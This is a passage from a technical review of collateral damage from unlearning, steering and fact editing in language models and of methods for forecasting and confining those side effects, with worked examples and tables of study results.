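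Every algorithm Zhao and colleagues tested did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that train on wrong labels for the forget set did especially badly. The researchers suggest that forcing a wrong label on one image also gives that label to its close neighbours. But the high- and low-entanglement forget sets contained different images, so they may also have differed in other ways, such as how many of their images the model had memorised. The researchers also found that memorised images were harder to unlearn.

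### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

In those experiments, the damage showed up as a higher average loss, but an average can hide complete failures on particular questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for such failures, which it calls knowledge holes. A question reveals a hole if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

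The evaluation began with nearby questions, which are harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set. If the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a nearby question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means unfinished or meaningless text. The first three methods in the table use gradient ascent or NPO to remove 50 harmful examples from Mistral-7B. RMU removes biological-weapons material from Zephyr-7B.

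| Method | Average score, nearby questions | Nearby answers with the lowest score, after | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent plus random answers (LLMU) | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| Ascent plus prediction penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPO plus retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 |

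MMLU scores showed almost no damage, although between a third and three quarters of the nearby answers had become worthless. MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, detected more of the damage from the gradient-based methods. The form of the test may therefore explain part of the difference, as it did when ablating the J-space left MMLU scores intact but ruined summaries and translations. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the three gradient-based methods, but these methods used TruthfulQA as their retain set, so it was unlikely to reveal a loss. Such a small and narrow retain set may also have led to more damage than a broader one would have.

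Ko and colleagues then looked for failures that were harder to predict. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions, rewarding it most for valid questions that drew gibberish from the unlearned model. Between 82 and 99 percent of the answers to these questions got the lowest score. The highest figure was 98.7 percent, or 74 of 75 questions, for RMU. These percentages show that severe failures exist and that a search can find them, but not how common they are, because the search kept only questions that the model had already failed. One of the failed questions asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

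When the researchers trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, its average score on nearby questions returned to about the original level. But harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10 percent with ordinary training, and to 90 percent when they trained it to match the original model's predictions. Much of the harmful knowledge had probably survived the unlearning, since training on harmless questions was enough to bring it back.

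They also expanded the retain set with questions the model had failed, then ran unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of nearby answers with the lowest score went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. Each new search found more failures. Protecting one set of questions seems to have moved the damage to others, although the large swings suggest that the results also vary a lot from run to run.

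*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that process images and text, though it tested mainly the text side. It is still unknown whether removing pictures of weapons harms recognition of tools or sports equipment.

### Damage by distance from the topic

Keywords divide questions into near and far, but damage can also fade gradually. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it as a curve:

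R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x from the target.

One study took 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biological weapons. For each topic, it ranked 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their similarity to the topic, as measured by a text-embedding model, and used a language model to write five questions about each article. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, those ranked between 100 and 250 cover wider groups of viruses, and those beyond 500 are unrelated. Human raters agreed with the ranking in 85 to 97 percent of comparisons between a very close topic and a distant one, but did no better than chance when both topics were distant.

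The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, using 352,961 different questions. Under every method, accuracy fell most on questions near the target knowledge, and it usually recovered as the questions got further away. Accuracy recovered smoothly under Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. Gradient ascent with a retain term caused steep losses at every distance. Shared structure would produce a loss that fades with distance, so the gradient ascent result looks more like general damage from too large a change.

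Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curve depends much more on the method than on the model. The evidence is good for ELM, whose curves were nearly identical in four model families, but they ran RMU on only two.

They also found that accuracy fell much less on questions about the nearest topics than on the original WMDP questions, even when a new question tested the same topic in different words. They suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave most of the underlying concept intact. Part of this difference arises because the nearest article is not always close in meaning. For example, the nearest article to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about a band's album. The difference also shrinks when distance is measured by similarity score instead of rank.

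### Similar wording or similar topic

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested the role of wording more directly. They removed facts about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B and compared how much this damaged its answers to three kinds of question. If the model has to forget J. K. Rowling, the first kind is about people connected with her, such as Emma Watson, and the second is about other writers, such as Mark Twain. The third kind, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?", is about unrelated people but has the same wording as a question in the forget set.

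To measure similarity of wording, they replaced names and dates with a placeholder and calculated

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one question into the other) / (length of the longer question).

Questions counted as similar if they scored at least 0.75 for similarity to the forget set. The other two kinds scored at most 0.4. The table shows the percentage loss in a score that combines answer quality and correctness. The last two methods train the model to reply "I don't know", one by plain fine-tuning and the other by training it to prefer that reply to the original answer.

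| Method | Connected people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know", fine-tuning | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Questions worded like those in the forget set lost the most under all four methods, dropping 3 to 12 points. Those that also shared the forget set's topic lost even more.

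A second test, on invented authors, does not support the conclusion. Chang and Lee report the same result, but their scores imply the opposite for three of the four methods. Under gradient ascent, for example, scores fell 35 percent on similarly worded questions and 42 percent on questions about other authors. Under NPO, both fell 61 percent. There were only 34 questions of each kind, so the direction of any difference is uncertain.

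Similarly worded questions may also have more in common than their wording. Two questions of the form "When was X born?" ask for the same kind of fact, so the model may use the same lookup for both. When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, the similar group still lost more under gradient ascent, 56 percent against 49 for a differently worded group. The exact words therefore cannot explain the whole effect, which could come from a shared way of looking up birth dates.

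Putting similarly worded questions in the retain set protected other questions of that kind better than putting in questions about connected people or people in the same profession. The average advantage was 15 points with ordinary training on the retain set and 7 points with a penalty on changed predictions. In many of the tests, similarly worded questions also protected the other groups about as well or better.

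### Departures from retraining

All these comparisons use the original model as the reference, so they count some appropriate changes as damage. If a model loses half its examples of couches, it should get somewhat worse at recognising couches. Dolgova and Stich compared image classifiers after unlearning with one retrained without the deleted images. They removed half the couch images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

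| Model | All test images | Remaining training images of couches | New images of couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent scores 33 points below retraining on the couches that should have stayed, though only 2.5 points below on the full test set. Across all classes, results generally differed most from retraining on images whose activations were closest to those of the deleted images. The random-label model is a partial exception because it matched retraining on new couches.

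Their theory, which covers linear and logistic models, also explains why testing only on the retain set can wrongly suggest that a model has fully recovered. With random labels on the forget set, enough training on the whole retain set restores agreement with a retrained model on the retained examples, but not on new examples that overlap with the deleted ones.

The last row shows their remedy, a local teacher, which is a small model trained on retained images close to the forget set. Its predictions replace the random labels. This gives the forget set more plausible answers, and it brought accuracy on the remaining couches to within about 2 points of a retrained model's.

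### What counts as near

In these studies, damage tends to concentrate near the target, but the researchers define "near" differently. Rinberg and colleagues use a separate embedding model to compare articles, Chang and Lee count the edits needed to turn one question into another, and Dolgova and Stich compare activations in the model before changing it. These measures can give opposite results. For example, questions about Nelson Mandela's and J. K. Rowling's dates of birth are far apart in topic but almost identical in wording.

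The overlap formula gives a reason to prefer the measure of similarity inside the model. Damage spreads through the weights and activations that two inputs share, so topic and wording should matter only to the extent that they increase this overlap. That would also explain why questions similar in both topic and wording lost the most. However, the direct evidence for the internal measure comes from image classifiers, and closeness in one layer's activations only approximates how much two inputs share weights.

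None of the studies computes all three distances for the same questions in the same unlearned language model, so it is unclear which distance best predicts the damage. For now, it is safer to test close neighbours of each kind: questions on the same topic, questions that ask for the same kind of fact, and inputs with similar activations.

### Knowledge with more than one source

The model should keep some facts in the forget set because other texts also contain them. For example, a newspaper may ask a developer to remove its report of an earthquake, but the model may also have learned about that earthquake from Wikipedia. The model should lose only the report's exact wording and the knowledge in the forget set that is not also in the retain set.

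Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test whether a model can forget a document without losing the facts it shares with other documents. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents with different styles, such as an interview and a timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more that appear only there. A model made to forget one document should forget those 12 and keep the other 60, who are five sixths of the people in the document.

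Most of the nine methods tested could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to remove its unique facts without damaging the shared ones. One would expect this from the loss functions. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every sentence in the forget set, including sentences about the shared professors, and relies on the retain term to restore what it should not have removed.

A fact can also survive because it follows from other facts. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) trained models to forget single facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, and then tested the same facts indirectly. If the fact is which country a film's director comes from, a two-step question names the film instead of the director, and an inverse question names the country and asks for the director. In Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct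 questions but only 0.209 on inverse ones, so, like a ROME edit, it had changed the facts mainly in one direction.

Dahal and colleagues added a loss term that preserves the answers to ten closely related facts. In Mistral-7B, this raised the score for keeping other knowledge from 0.717 with NPO alone to 0.839. For that test, they chose facts from which the forgotten one can't be deduced in three steps or fewer. This makes the scoring fair, but it leaves out the hardest cases, in which a developer wants to keep facts that imply the one to be removed.

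Those cases matter most for dangerous knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which models rebuilt a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a complete removal would have to include those pieces. If a model can work out a toxin's recipe from ordinary chemistry, the developer has to remove some of that chemistry or accept that the model can still produce the recipe. Some of the lost chemistry would then be an entailed change, and a test that counts every wrong chemistry answer as collateral damage would penalise the developer for making it.

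## Forecasting side effects before the intervention

Researchers found almost all of the side effects described so far by changing a model and then testing it. This takes a lot of compute when there are many candidate changes. A developer with 100 possible forget sets, for example, would have to run unlearning 100 times and test 100 models. A forecast estimates the side effects before the change is made, using the original model, the data or both.

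In the linear model, a change δ moves reader k by r_k·δ, so a forecast needs to estimate both the change that reaches the reader and what the reader responds to. Researchers can estimate both from activations for steering, but for unlearning and fact edits they have mostly relied on indirect measures, such as how similar two texts are.

### Measuring the side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues checked their forecasts against measured side effects, which they recorded in a cross-effect matrix. This table has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each behaviour that might change as a result. The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. They used three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

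Each steering vector came from about 50 pairs of prompts and was added at one middle layer. A behaviour got a row only if its vector reliably moved that behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. All 67 behaviours stayed as columns, because steering one behaviour can change another that has no reliable vector of its own.

Filling in a row took four steps:

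1. Find the widest range of steering strengths, negative and positive, at which the text stays coherent.
2. Steer at five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts include ambiguous requests, angry messages and borderline harmful requests, since a behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear.
3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
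4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, then average the slopes over the prompts.

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1, so the effect over the whole range is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points. Each model's matrix required about 128,000 answers.

Steering one behaviour typically had about 22 to 33 significant side effects, or 33 to 50 percent of the tested pairs. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest was a 1.09-point increase in initiative from steering towards clear explanations of policy. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. In a small control test, random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007 points.

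A single pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix. Multiplying one number for each steered behaviour by one number for each affected behaviour reproduces that share. The pattern is roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Vectors at one end add examples, suggestions and step-by-step teaching, and make the text less concise. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that response length could predict, so it is not just the result of a judge giving longer answers higher scores.

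But a check for wordiness would miss many side effects, because about half of the significant effects were mostly independent of this pattern. Most of the effects on safety behaviours in the Gemma models were also mostly independent of it.

The scores may not be fully reliable. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge model's scores, the researcher's ratings agreed with the judge's well enough to meet the study's standard on only four behaviours. However, a second judge model ranked a sample of the answers in almost the same order as the first, with a correlation of 0.93.

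### Why cosine similarity fails

The usual shortcut is to compare two steering vectors, A and B, by cosine similarity and expect similar vectors to have similar effects. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but steering with A may change the behavior B targets more than steering with B changes the behavior A targets.

Suppose two behaviours have these steering vectors and readers:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Reader |
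|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.6) |

Each vector raises its own behaviour. Steering with vector A also raises behaviour B, by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.5. Steering with vector B lowers behaviour A, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. The cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.6, so any rule based only on cosine similarity must predict the same sign for both side effects and get one wrong.

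In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Almost all of these reversals appeared again when the researchers split the prompts into two halves.

For behaviours left out of the fitting, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the effects. The best of five variants explained 23 percent. It first "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that the directions in which they usually vary most count for less. Whitening helped in the Gemma models but not in Qwen, and nobody could have known this without measuring the effects.

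The reversals can explain only part of this failure. A symmetric rule gets one of the two signs wrong in each reversed pair, so with 18 to 26 percent of pairs reversed, it could still get 87 to 91 percent of the signs right. A more general problem is that a steering vector for B produces B, but may differ a lot from the direction to which the model's computations for B are sensitive.

A related safety check compares a steering vector with the model's refusal direction, with low similarity taken as a sign that the vector is safe. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal in any of their models. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that the similarity did predict unsafe answers. The prompts may explain the difference, because Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues used much more varied prompts.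 Either way, low similarity is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

### The propagation map

Ong and colleagues' own forecast estimates what the steering vector becomes a few layers later, and compares the result with a separate direction for each behaviour that might change. It uses only unsteered text:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the model. Record the activations at the layer where the steering vector would go in and at a readout layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score each answer.
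2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the readout activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the readout activation from the earlier one. This is the propagation map.
4. For a steering vector v_i, calculate

forecast = (W v_i)·r_j.

A positive result predicts that steering behaviour i will raise behaviour j, and a negative result predicts that it will lower it.

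For example, take a steering vector v = (1, 0) and a probe r = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, which predicts a decrease. If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), the forecast is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which predicts an increase. The method can also predict that steering behaviour A increases behaviour B while steering B decreases A, because each forecast uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other.

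To test it, the researchers forecast the effects of each steered behaviour without using its measured effects. They included only target behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, between 37 and 46 per model. The table shows the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
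| Cosine similarity, whitened | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation between 0.83 and 0.91. The map forecasts better than cosine similarity but falls well short of that limit. When the researchers included all 67 targets, the map's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

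The forecast is more useful for predicting the sign of an effect. Among the 10 percent of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68, 78 and 71 percent of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time.

Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, though, scoring 66, 75 and 67 percent, and the differences were within the margin of error. The map's main advantages are that it ranks the whole list of side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

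The propagation map is weak at predicting which side effects will be large. The tenth it flagged contained only 18 to 23 percent of the largest measured effects. A simpler rule, which ranks each target behaviour by how much it moved on average when the researchers steered other behaviours, found more of them. Between 42 and 54 percent of this rule's top five choices were among the largest effects, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the propagation map. Some behaviours are easy to disturb. The identity of the target alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in effect size, while the identity of the steered behaviour explained only 5 to 15 percent. However, the simpler rule requires measured effects from earlier steering.

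The probes seem to cause most of the error. Running the real intervention and applying the same probes to the resulting activations gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.45, hardly better than the forecast. Fitting the readout directions to measured steering effects instead raised correlations for new steered behaviours to 0.65–0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text finds activations that accompany a behaviour, and these may differ from the ones that cause it.

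### Comparing candidate directions

A developer may only need to know which of several directions will cause the least disturbance overall. The length of W v gives a rough answer because it estimates how large the push will be at the readout layer. Its rank correlation with a vector's total side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Disruptive vectors had to be used at lower strengths, which complicates the comparison. After adjusting for strength, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

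Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made similar comparisons for features found by sparse autoencoders. By the same linear reasoning, steering along a direction should disturb many later features if the direction overlaps with what they respond to. Calculating every overlap would take a lot of computation, so Duan used simpler measurements, such as how close the direction is to those of other features, which features are often active together, and how much the direction would change the token scores if added directly to the output.

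Duan tested 300 features in each of four models. A regression on these measurements predicted how many later features would change by more than a set amount, with rank correlations from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Duan then used the forecasts to pick the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest from a group left out of the fitting. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect on the output. The reduction was 13 percent in GPT-2 small, 4 percent in Gemma, and too small to confirm in Pythia-70M.

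Crowding among directions was the best single predictor of disturbance in GPT-2, while the effect on token scores was the best in Pythia and Llama, so a rule learned on one model may fail on another. Duan counted disturbed features, many of which may never affect what a user reads.

### Forecasting the damage from unlearning

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) forecast the damage from unlearning using the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and made ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They ran unlearning separately on each of the 100 sets, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested how well each resulting model predicted passages from every subject area.

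The experiments used gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for the tokens it should forget. With gradient ascent in Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same domain, and 2.42 times on passages from other domains. For every method and model, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other domains. NPO and UNDIAL raised it much less than gradient ascent did, to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original value on the forget set.

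The researchers also tested the model with multiple-choice questions based on the passages, but only for gradient ascent in Llama. Accuracy fell in the same order, by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same domain and 2.9 on other domains. The gap between the last two figures is much smaller than expected from the perplexities, so a large difference in perplexity may mean only a small difference in lost knowledge.

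#### The damage ratio

The forecast's target is the damage ratio, which compares the harm to an evaluation set e with the forgetting achieved on the forget set f:

ρ = log(perplexity of e after / before) / log(perplexity of f after / before).

A ratio of 0 means the evaluation set is unharmed, and a ratio of 1 means it is harmed as much as the forget set. For gradient ascent in Llama, the ratio calculated from average perplexities is log 3.80 / log 5.20, or about 0.81, for the same domain and log 2.42 / log 5.20, or about 0.54, for other domains.

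The ratio does not measure total damage. If unlearning raises perplexity by 5 percent on the forget set and 4 percent on its neighbours, ρ is about 0.80, nearly the same as in the much more destructive run above. The division also makes the ratio sensitive to small measurement errors when the model has forgotten very little.

#### Inputs and accuracy

To make a forecast, a developer runs both sets of texts through a small text-embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector. The developer then calculates 80 measurements from the vectors and the texts themselves. These describe each set and how the two sets relate, and include average text length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the sets. A regression fitted to earlier unlearning runs predicts the ratio from these measurements.

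The distance between the average vectors of the forget and evaluation sets was the strongest predictor of damage, which was greater when the sets were closer. Differences in length and vocabulary between the sets were also predictive, as was the make-up of the forget set. Long forget passages that closely resembled one another tended to do more damage. Measurements of the evaluation set alone were less predictive. In steering, by contrast, the affected behaviour largely determined the size of the effect.

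The researchers tried a linear regression and two regressions based on decision trees. They first cross-validated them on nine domains, leaving out all the forget sets from one domain at a time, and then tested them on forget sets from a held-out tenth domain. A developer would have to choose a regression before seeing results from the new domain, so the table shows results for the one that did best in cross-validation. R² is the share of the variation in ρ that the forecast explains.

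| Model and method | R² in cross-validation | R² on the tenth domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Choosing the best regression after seeing the results raises the values in the last column to between 0.58 and 0.89. The forecasts clearly carry over to a new subject, but less well for gradient ascent and NPO. The final test covered only one subject, so the figures for another could be quite different.

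The method is meant for ranking candidates, and how well it does this is less clear. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 in cross-validation, but a later comparison, described as using the same procedure, gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama. In that comparison, forecasts based only on the sets' average vectors had correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, so the other measurements improve the forecasts for gradient ascent and NPO but not for UNDIAL.

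It is similarly uncertain how much the choice of forget set matters. Su and colleagues say that the damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across the 100 forget sets. But 2.15 is also 5.20 divided by 2.42, which they report elsewhere as the difference between the forget set and other domains. If the figure for variation across forget sets is a mistake, screening them could help more or less than Su and colleagues suggest.

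The method also takes many unlearning runs to set up. The researchers fitted a separate forecast for each model and unlearning method, using 90 completed runs each time. That makes sense for a developer who expects many removal requests for the same model, but not for one with a single request. The researchers also did not test methods that scramble activations, such as RMU.

### Gradient similarity for fact edits

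Gradients offer a way to forecast the effect of an edit without any earlier edits to learn from. Let ℓ_x be the log-probability of the answer to question x, and let g_x be its gradient, which lists how quickly ℓ_x changes with each weight. A small training step that makes this answer more likely changes the weights by η g_x, where η is the step size. For another question y, a first-order expansion gives

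change in ℓ_y ≈ g_y·(η g_x) = η (g_y·g_x).

For x itself, the change is η (g_x·g_x). The second answer therefore moves by

(g_y·g_x)/(g_x·g_x)

times as much as the first. This is the same kind of overlap fraction as in the formulas for ROME and gradient ascent. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, (g_y·g_x)/(‖g_y‖ ‖g_x‖).

Suppose g_x = (3, 4), g_y = (4, 3) and η = 0.01. The log-probability of x rises by 0.25, and that of y by 0.24. The cosine similarity of the gradients is 24/25 = 0.96. If g_y were (0.4, 0.3), the cosine similarity would still be 0.96, but the log-probability of y would rise by only 0.024. Cosine similarity ignores the length of g_y, which partly determines how much the log-probability of y changes.

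#### The 2024 results

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this measure with ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, using RippleEdits questions whose answers should change after an edit. The higher the gradient similarity between the edited fact and a question, the more likely the correct new answer became, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

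The edited models gave wrong answers in three situations. After an edit that gave Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian citizenship, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. When asked what language he speaks, a model could also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient similarity was higher for the wrong answer. After a fact was edited in one language, the bilingual model Baichuan often failed to give the new answer in another, and gradient similarity was close to zero.

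In all three cases, the similarity predicted what the model did reasonably well, but it predicted poorly whether the answer was right. A high score means that the edit will probably change an answer, and someone still has to decide whether that answer should change.

For answers that should have stayed the same, which matter most for side effects, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in probability. They present this as a sign that the measure is specific to wanted changes, but it also means the measure could not forecast unwanted ones.

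#### Later tests

Huang and colleagues found much the same in their comparison of editing methods. They measured gradient similarity before each edit and sorted the edits into three groups by similarity. For most methods, edits with higher similarity produced more of the wanted changes, but similarity was only weakly related to damage to other facts.

The density of the facts to be kept was a better predictor of damage. Huang and colleagues measured density as the inverse of the average squared distance of the facts' keys from their mean. For example, keys at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have a density of 1.5, while keys at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have a density of 150. Damage increased with density without a comparable increase in wanted changes. This may be because facts about the same subject have similar keys, so a dense group may consist of facts about the subject of the edit. Huang and colleagues treat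 all these patterns as correlations, not causes.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, 2026) compared gradient similarity with a simpler measure called CLaRE. CLaRE is the cosine similarity between two facts' activations, each taken at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the model. They tested both measures on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, with five editing methods. Each pair had one fact to edit and one to leave alone.

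CLaRE had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change in the second fact, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. CLaRE also needs far less storage, because it stores a few kilobytes per fact, while gradient similarity stores a gradient as large as the model for each one.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier failure on facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues counted increases and decreases in probability separately, while Baser and colleagues measured only the size of the change. If an edit makes some correct answers more likely and others less likely, the average change could be near zero even when the disturbance is large. Gradient similarity might then predict disturbance without predicting harm, and the same could be true of CLaRE.

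The high correlations may also be inflated. Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to produce a higher rank correlation than random pairs would. In a second analysis of the same pairs, CLaRE's correlations with the overall shift in Llama 3's output were 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. Even the lower figures are well above those for gradient similarity in that model.

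CLaRE is better at identifying facts that are probably safe than facts that will change. Pairs with a similarity below about 0.7 usually showed little effect, while effects above that level varied widely. When the researchers changed Denmark's capital to London, the model's answer for Sweden's capital hardly changed, although the similarity was 0.88. Like ROME's keys, CLaRE's activations are identical for questions that begin with the same words up to the end of the subject's name, so the measure cannot be used to predict which of that subject's other facts will change.

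### Learning from earlier fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a whole task makes forecasting from gradients even harder. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) compared the gradients of new tasks with those of texts from the model's original training. In OLMo-1B, this comparison had a correlation of only 0.06 with how much the model later forgot each text. Using the actual change in the weights instead of the task's gradient did not help. Fine-tuning may move the weights too far for the first-order expansion to hold. The size of the intervention also mattered in *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), where a simple forecast based on output scores worked well when training adjusted only the output layer, but not when it adjusted the whole model or used LoRA.

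Jin and Ren forecast side effects more successfully by using a record of earlier damage. They fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and recorded how much each model forgot of roughly 140,000 texts. As with the cross-effect matrix, a few patterns explained most of the variation, with three accounting for at least 69 percent. Forgetting in newer and more capable models generally took more patterns to explain.

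One method forecasts the damage from a new task by measuring forgetting on 30 random texts, finding earlier tasks that caused similar forgetting on those texts, and using the results from those tasks to estimate forgetting on the remaining texts. In one test, its forecasts of which examples a model would forget had an F1 score of 58, against 6 for random guessing. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged examples that were forgotten with the share of forgotten examples that were flagged. The method avoids most of the testing but not all of the training, because the model still needs some fine-tuning on the new task before the 30 measurements.

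For steering too, copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour already measured gave better forecasts than the propagation map in all three models. A developer who often changes the same model would therefore benefit from keeping the results of every earlier test.

### Using a forecast to make decisions

A forecast can help a developer decide which tests to run first. In the steering experiments, testing the tenth of effects that the propagation map predicted to be largest would have found about twice as many of the actual largest effects as testing a random tenth. Testing the top half would have found 62 to 69 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent for a random half. The forecast therefore helps most when the developer has time for very few tests. Measurements from earlier steering, if available, are a better guide to which behaviours will change a lot, and the propagation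 map can add the likely direction of each change.

Forecasts can also help a developer drop a candidate. If two forget sets would remove the same dangerous knowledge, but one has a much higher predicted damage ratio for medicine, it makes sense to try the other first. This comparison is only fair within one model and unlearning method, since the ratio doesn't reflect differences in total damage. A developer could also drop a steering vector with an unusually large W v if another vector has the same intended effect. Jin and Ren used their forecasts to choose which old texts to mix into fine-tuning, which reduced forgetting more than choosing texts at random.

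No current forecast is accurate enough for a developer to approve a change without testing it. A developer might accept at most a 1-point drop in refusals of harmful requests, for example, but the propagation map does not predict the drop in points. The map can also only cover behaviours for which someone has trained a probe, and it cannot distinguish side effects from entailed changes.

The developer should also test some randomly chosen behaviours that the forecast ranks as unlikely to change. If four out of 20 such tests show a large effect, around a fifth of the behaviours that looked safe may be affected, and the developer needs to test many more of them before using the model.

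## Keeping the change confined

If a forecast or test shows that a planned change to a shared representation will disturb behaviours worth keeping, the developer may still be able to avoid this by shifting the representation in a different direction, changing it only on some inputs, or leaving it alone and changing one of the computations that use it.

### Protecting chosen readers

In the example with three readers, an engineer adds (2, 0) to the activation to raise reader a = (1, 0) by 2. This also moves reader b = (0.6, 0.8) by 1.2. To keep b still, the engineer needs a push (2, y) for which

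0.6 × 2 + 0.8y = 0,

so y = −1.5. The push (2, −1.5) moves a by 2 and b by 0. But it moves reader c = (0, 1) by −1.5, and the original push did not move c at all.

The new push is also longer, at 2.5 instead of 2. For two readers of length 1, the shortest push that moves a by 2 and leaves b alone has length

2 / √(1 − (a·b)²).

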